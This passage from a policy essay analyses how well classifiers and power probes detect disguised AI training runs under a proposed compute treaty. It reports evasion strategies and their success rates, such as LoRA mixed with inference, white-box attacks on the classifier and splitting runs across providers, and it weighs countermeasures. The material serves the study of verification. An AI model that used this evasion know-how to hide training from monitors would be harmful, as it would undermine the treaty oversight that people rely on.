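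| Spreading the job over several chips | 4 | 72 to 100% | 99.6 to 100% |
| Attackers who could examine the classifier | 2 | not measured | 43 to 87% |

A classifier that had examples of a family caught that family every time. Against unfamiliar disguises, the average was 95.2% for the 18 families whose designers had no inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% for all 20. (Gargiulo and Kulp cite the second average as 98.2%, but that is the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection of recordings.)

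Both averages weight every family equally, as if an operator chose a disguise at random. A real operator would test several beforehand and use the one that worked best, so the lowest detection rates matter more than the average. Detection rates were below 90% for five of the 20 families, including three from attackers without inside knowledge, at 59%, 80% and 87%.

The other two families came from the last round, in which the attackers had white-box access, meaning they could study how the classifier worked. These attackers evaded the previous round's classifier up to 94% of the time. Once the classifier had examples of the other white-box family, it caught 87% of disguised full-model training but only 43% of disguised LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. The 43% is an average over just three variants, so it is rough.

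The multi-chip results look much better, at 99.6% or more, but they come from only six variants, on servers with at most eight chips. Each variant was a multi-chip version of a disguise that Rahman and Tajdari had tried on a single chip, so the examples always included close variants of the family left out. The baseline classifier's 72 to 100% may be a fairer guide to performance on a new kind of multi-chip disguise.

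Some disguises increased power use outside the graphics chip. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and measured the whole machine's power with a household smart plug. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the machine drew 68 to 80 watts more than the graphics chip's telemetry showed. Under four of the disguise families, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because the disguise kept the computer's main processor busy. The chip's telemetry cannot record this extra power, but a verifier who also had a meter at the wall could look for it. However, a test on one desktop is little evidence about a server hall.

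### The price in speed

Rahman and Tajdari call the economics of disguise "unviable at frontier scale", but they did not measure how much any disguise slowed training. Gargiulo and Kulp did. They recorded 680 disguised jobs on their H200, ten for each of 17 models under each of four strategies. They defined the cost as

cost = 1 − (disguised training speed / speed of open full fine-tuning)

where speed means real training tokens per second. A disguised run therefore takes 1 / (1 − cost) times as long as an open one. They published costs for four of the models, with between 4 and 21 billion weights.

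| Strategy | Training speed lost | Caught without examples of disguise | Caught with examples of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 28 to 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling the work | 39 to 42% | 74 to 92% | 100% |
| Diluting training with inference | 48 to 56% | 80 to 100% | 99 to 100% |
| Diluting LoRA with inference | 34 to 69% | 30 to 74% | 48 to 88% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 34 to 69% | 90 to 100% | 98 to 100% |

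The detection ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The interval for this strategy's average detection rate, 48 to 88%, is 40 percentage points wide. The test included only 17 models, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of models.

None of the four strategies hid training well with only a small loss of speed. The classifier always caught the disguise that slowed training least, by 28% on one model. The only strategy that often escaped detection, LoRA mixed with inference, can reduce speed by more than two-thirds. The inference causes that loss, since LoRA by itself is usually much faster than full fine-tuning.

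How much such a slowdown deters depends on the limit on training operations. The three strategies that train the whole model reduced speed by 28 to 56%, making a run 1.4 to 2.3 times as long. On 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 160 to 270 days instead of 117, a delay that would matter to a company racing its rivals. A run of 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, would take 39 to 64 hours instead of 28, which hardly anyone would notice. Kimpson and colleagues found a similar penalty in their simulated data centre, where the one disguise that often evaded detection by the building's meter needed 93 to 267% more computing to train a model equally well.

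The added rule in the last row checks for the brief dip in current that an optimizer update leaves behind. It works well, but Gargiulo and Kulp wrote it after finding out which disguise escaped, and it targets that disguise's remaining trace. Unlike the rest of the column, the 98 to 100% is therefore not a result for an unfamiliar disguise.

A classifier's detection rate on disguised training also means little without its false-alarm rate on the same operator's permitted work. Neither team has measured that false-alarm rate on a busy commercial service.

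### Why light fine-tuning is hardest to catch

The weakest result in both studies was for LoRA on a single chip, because LoRA's weight update is small. Full training updates every weight, which moves a lot of data and takes a noticeable share of each step. LoRA updates only a small fraction as many, so its update is short. When a classifier summarises a whole recording in a few dozen numbers, the update barely changes those numbers.

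A frontier pretraining run is harder to disguise than a LoRA job because it has to update all of its weights, which requires thousands of chips to exchange gradients. A disguise would need to hide the weight updates, the network traffic and the chips' synchronized activity at once, on every monitored chip. LoRA also adapts an existing model rather than building a new one. A LoRA job can fall far below the draft treaty's lower threshold, in which case a rule on large runs would not cover it.

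The weakness matters much more under a rule that permits only inference, because a single optimizer update breaks it. The verifier's classifier would be least reliable at detecting the smallest violations. How serious that is depends on what someone can do with a little fine-tuning, which is enough for some purposes. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, note that researchers have cheaply removed the safety training from models whose weights are public. Ansari likewise concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platform that runs it can survive.

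Reinforcement learning is a further concern because it also mixes weight updates with long stretches of inference, and neither study lists it among its workloads. A verifier would want recordings of undisguised reinforcement learning before relying on any published detection rate.

Long observation should help, at least in principle. If a monitor catches 48% of five-second recordings and its misses fall at random, the chance that it misses ten in a row is

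0.52^10 ≈ 0.0014

or about one in 700. But the misses probably don't fall at random. The wide interval across models suggests that some models are much easier to hide than others, and a job that fools the classifier once may fool it all week. Gargiulo and Kulp could test this by publishing detection rates for hour-long recordings of each model.

### Splitting a run across providers

A customer might also avoid a threshold by splitting a run among several accounts or cloud companies. Heim and colleagues compare this to structuring, which means breaking a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a report. They think a split run is fairly easy to detect within one provider, which has all the records, but much harder to detect across several, which would have to share client data without exposing trade secrets or breaking competition law.

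Seferis and Fist argue that large training runs can feasibly be detected even when they are spread across providers. They distinguish between splitting a run into sequential pieces, splitting it into parallel pieces, and disguising it as other work. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers identify their customers and share records of large jobs, and that a developer wants a finished model within about 18 months.

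The method works on records that providers mostly collect already. It compares each job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and traffic between servers. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two as potentially training, and a job below all three as something else. The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, including parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or the combined speed is too high, it marks the customer for inspection.

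Disguising a training run does little against this method because the method counts how much computation the rented chips could have done. A disguise that halves the speed of training doubles the chip-hours the customer must rent, which raises the total.

The weakness of the speed threshold is the number of honest customers it would flag. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. Under the earlier assumptions for H100s, a threshold that stretches a run of 10^26 operations to three years equals the speed of about 1,100 chips. Any company serving a popular chatbot would exceed it. Seferis and Fist accept this because few companies operate at that scale and they consider an unnecessary inspection a minor burden. That is reasonable if the inspection is a request for logs, but less so if it is a report to the government.

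The method is therefore a good screen, but it doesn't show what a large customer is doing. For that, the provider needs a way to classify jobs, and Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier as the way to do this. They warn that the defence against splitting "collapses" if customers can disguise training from each provider. Seferis and Fist ran no experiments, so nobody has tested their method together with the classifier.

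They identify one case where their method fails, when training is split into parts that hardly communicate. At the time they thought this unlikely to work at frontier scale, because the published experiments were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats it as a more serious concern. It cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at separate sites that exchanged updates far less often than the chips in an ordinary cluster do, and concludes that such methods make parallel splitting "significantly more feasible than before". It gives a much less certain estimate of how likely anyone is to try.

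The latest estimate is for privately owned chips outside any cloud, at sites too small to require monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its staff's conference papers describes a simulation by Rahman in which such hardware, costing under $4 billion in total, performs more than 10^26 operations. At $30,000 a chip, that sum would buy up to about 130,000 H100s. The draft treaty does not require monitoring of sites with 16 or fewer, so keeping that many chips unmonitored would take more than 8,000 sites. A large state or company could afford this, but it would have to buy, house and maintain all the chips without attracting attention.

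This is why the proposed countermeasures focus on chips and people more than signals. MIRI lists chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds surprise inspections, since evidence found at one site could expose the rest of the network, and concludes that such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. That seems plausible for 8,000 sites but much less certain for the few dozen that a run nearer 10^24 operations might need. In both cases, the conclusion depends on how well investigators would perform, which experiments on chips cannot confirm.

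### Does the defender have the advantage?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". Their main reason is the extra work of the backward pass, which an evader can hide or reduce but not avoid. Their results for several chips also support this conclusion, since a disguise must work on every chip at once.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought many signals of this kind would be "easily spoofable" by a state, for example by making training 20% slower so that it looked like inference. Later measurements are some evidence against that example. All of the strategies Gargiulo and Kulp tried had an overhead of more than 20%, and their detector still caught most of them. But Scher and Thiergart's argument was also about how much overhead a state would accept. A state that would accept a 20% loss to win a military advantage might well accept 50%, and the published tests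 don't cover disguises that only a state could afford to develop.

Who moves last may matter more than the price of disguising training. In Rahman and Tajdari's contest the defender always moved last, and the classifier caught every run in every family of disguise only after it had received examples from each family. Under a treaty the operator might move last, because the two governments would agree on a classifier and the operator could then test disguises against it in private for as long as it liked.

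Rahman and Tajdari treat an attacker with inside knowledge as a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The LessWrong post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* objects that no theft would be necessary. Rival states would each insist on inspecting the classifier before accepting its verdicts, so the operator would have a copy from the start. This seems right for a treaty, and it makes the 43 to 87% in the last row of the first table more relevant to treaty inspectors than the 95.2% average. The average is more relevant to a cloud provider, which can keep its classifier secret and change it at any time.

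The post suggests publishing the algorithm while keeping secret when and where the verifier samples. The verifier could also store its readings and run better classifiers on them later. An operator would then have to fool detectors that do not exist yet, which is much harder. But stored readings also let the verifier extract more secrets as its analysis improves, a worry Daley raised about compute monitoring in general.

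Rahman and Tajdari call for more white-box rounds to learn whether resistance improves each time or whether an attacker with the classifier can always win, and at what loss of performance. Until someone runs these rounds, I would put little weight on any general claim about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

### When the readings cannot be trusted

All the results for the 20 families assume that attackers can change the work but not the telemetry the chip reports. That is true of a cloud customer, but not of a state that runs its own data centre, unless its chips have the hardware protections described earlier, which do not exist yet.

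Gargiulo and Kulp's external probe removes that assumption, but they tested it on one chip. The most reassuring figures, which are for several chips, apply where the monitor's owner also owns the machines. An inspector in a rival's data centre can rely only on single-chip results and simulations. Ansari surveyed twenty ways to govern inference and rated none as adequate against a highly capable state.

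Scher and Thiergart's preferred answer is to restrict what the chips can do, so that less depends on interpreting what they did. They would divide a data centre into groups of 128 H100s with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Using published figures for Llama 3.1, the 405-billion-weight model, they estimate how much data each group must exchange with the outside:

| Activity | Data per second for each group |
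|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13 megabytes |
| Text inference | 85 kilobytes |

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference. If low-communication methods cut training traffic 10,000-fold, which is a rough guess at what research might achieve, the gap would still be about 150-fold. An illustrative limit of 125 kilobytes a second would permit text inference and slow training with those methods about a hundredfold.

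Such a limit does not depend on recognising a disguise, because a slow link carries few gradients whatever the power readings are. But loading the full Llama model through it would take about 75 days, so inspectors would have to allow short periods at full speed. Services that produce images or video might not fit under the limit, and it would not stop light fine-tuning inside a single group. The limit would also need revising as training methods improved, and Scher and Thiergart concede that such improvements could eventually make the approach useless.

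### What nobody has tested

No one has published a test of disguised training on a real frontier cluster. The largest disguised job in published tests ran on eight chips in one server. The slowdown from a disguise may be worse on thousands of chips, because they wait for one another, or milder if the developer finds ways to make the disguise more efficient.

No one has tested an attacker who adapts to an external probe. Gargiulo and Kulp fixed their four strategies in advance, and Kimpson did not tune any disguise against the signature check. Only the telemetry study let attackers respond to the detector, and this lowered detection more than anything else in that study. Adapting would probably lower detection by probes too, although the drop might be smaller because the operator has limited control over fast changes in current. The recordings from both probe studies are public, so a defender's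 laboratory could start its tests with those.

The last gap is that none of the published disguises imitated benchmarks, acceptance tests or maintenance. This is harder to fix with a better classifier, because some of these permitted jobs do train a model for a few minutes and a correct detector ought to flag them. They differ from a violation in purpose and length, so the verifier would need advance notice, a record of what ran and sometimes an inspector on site.
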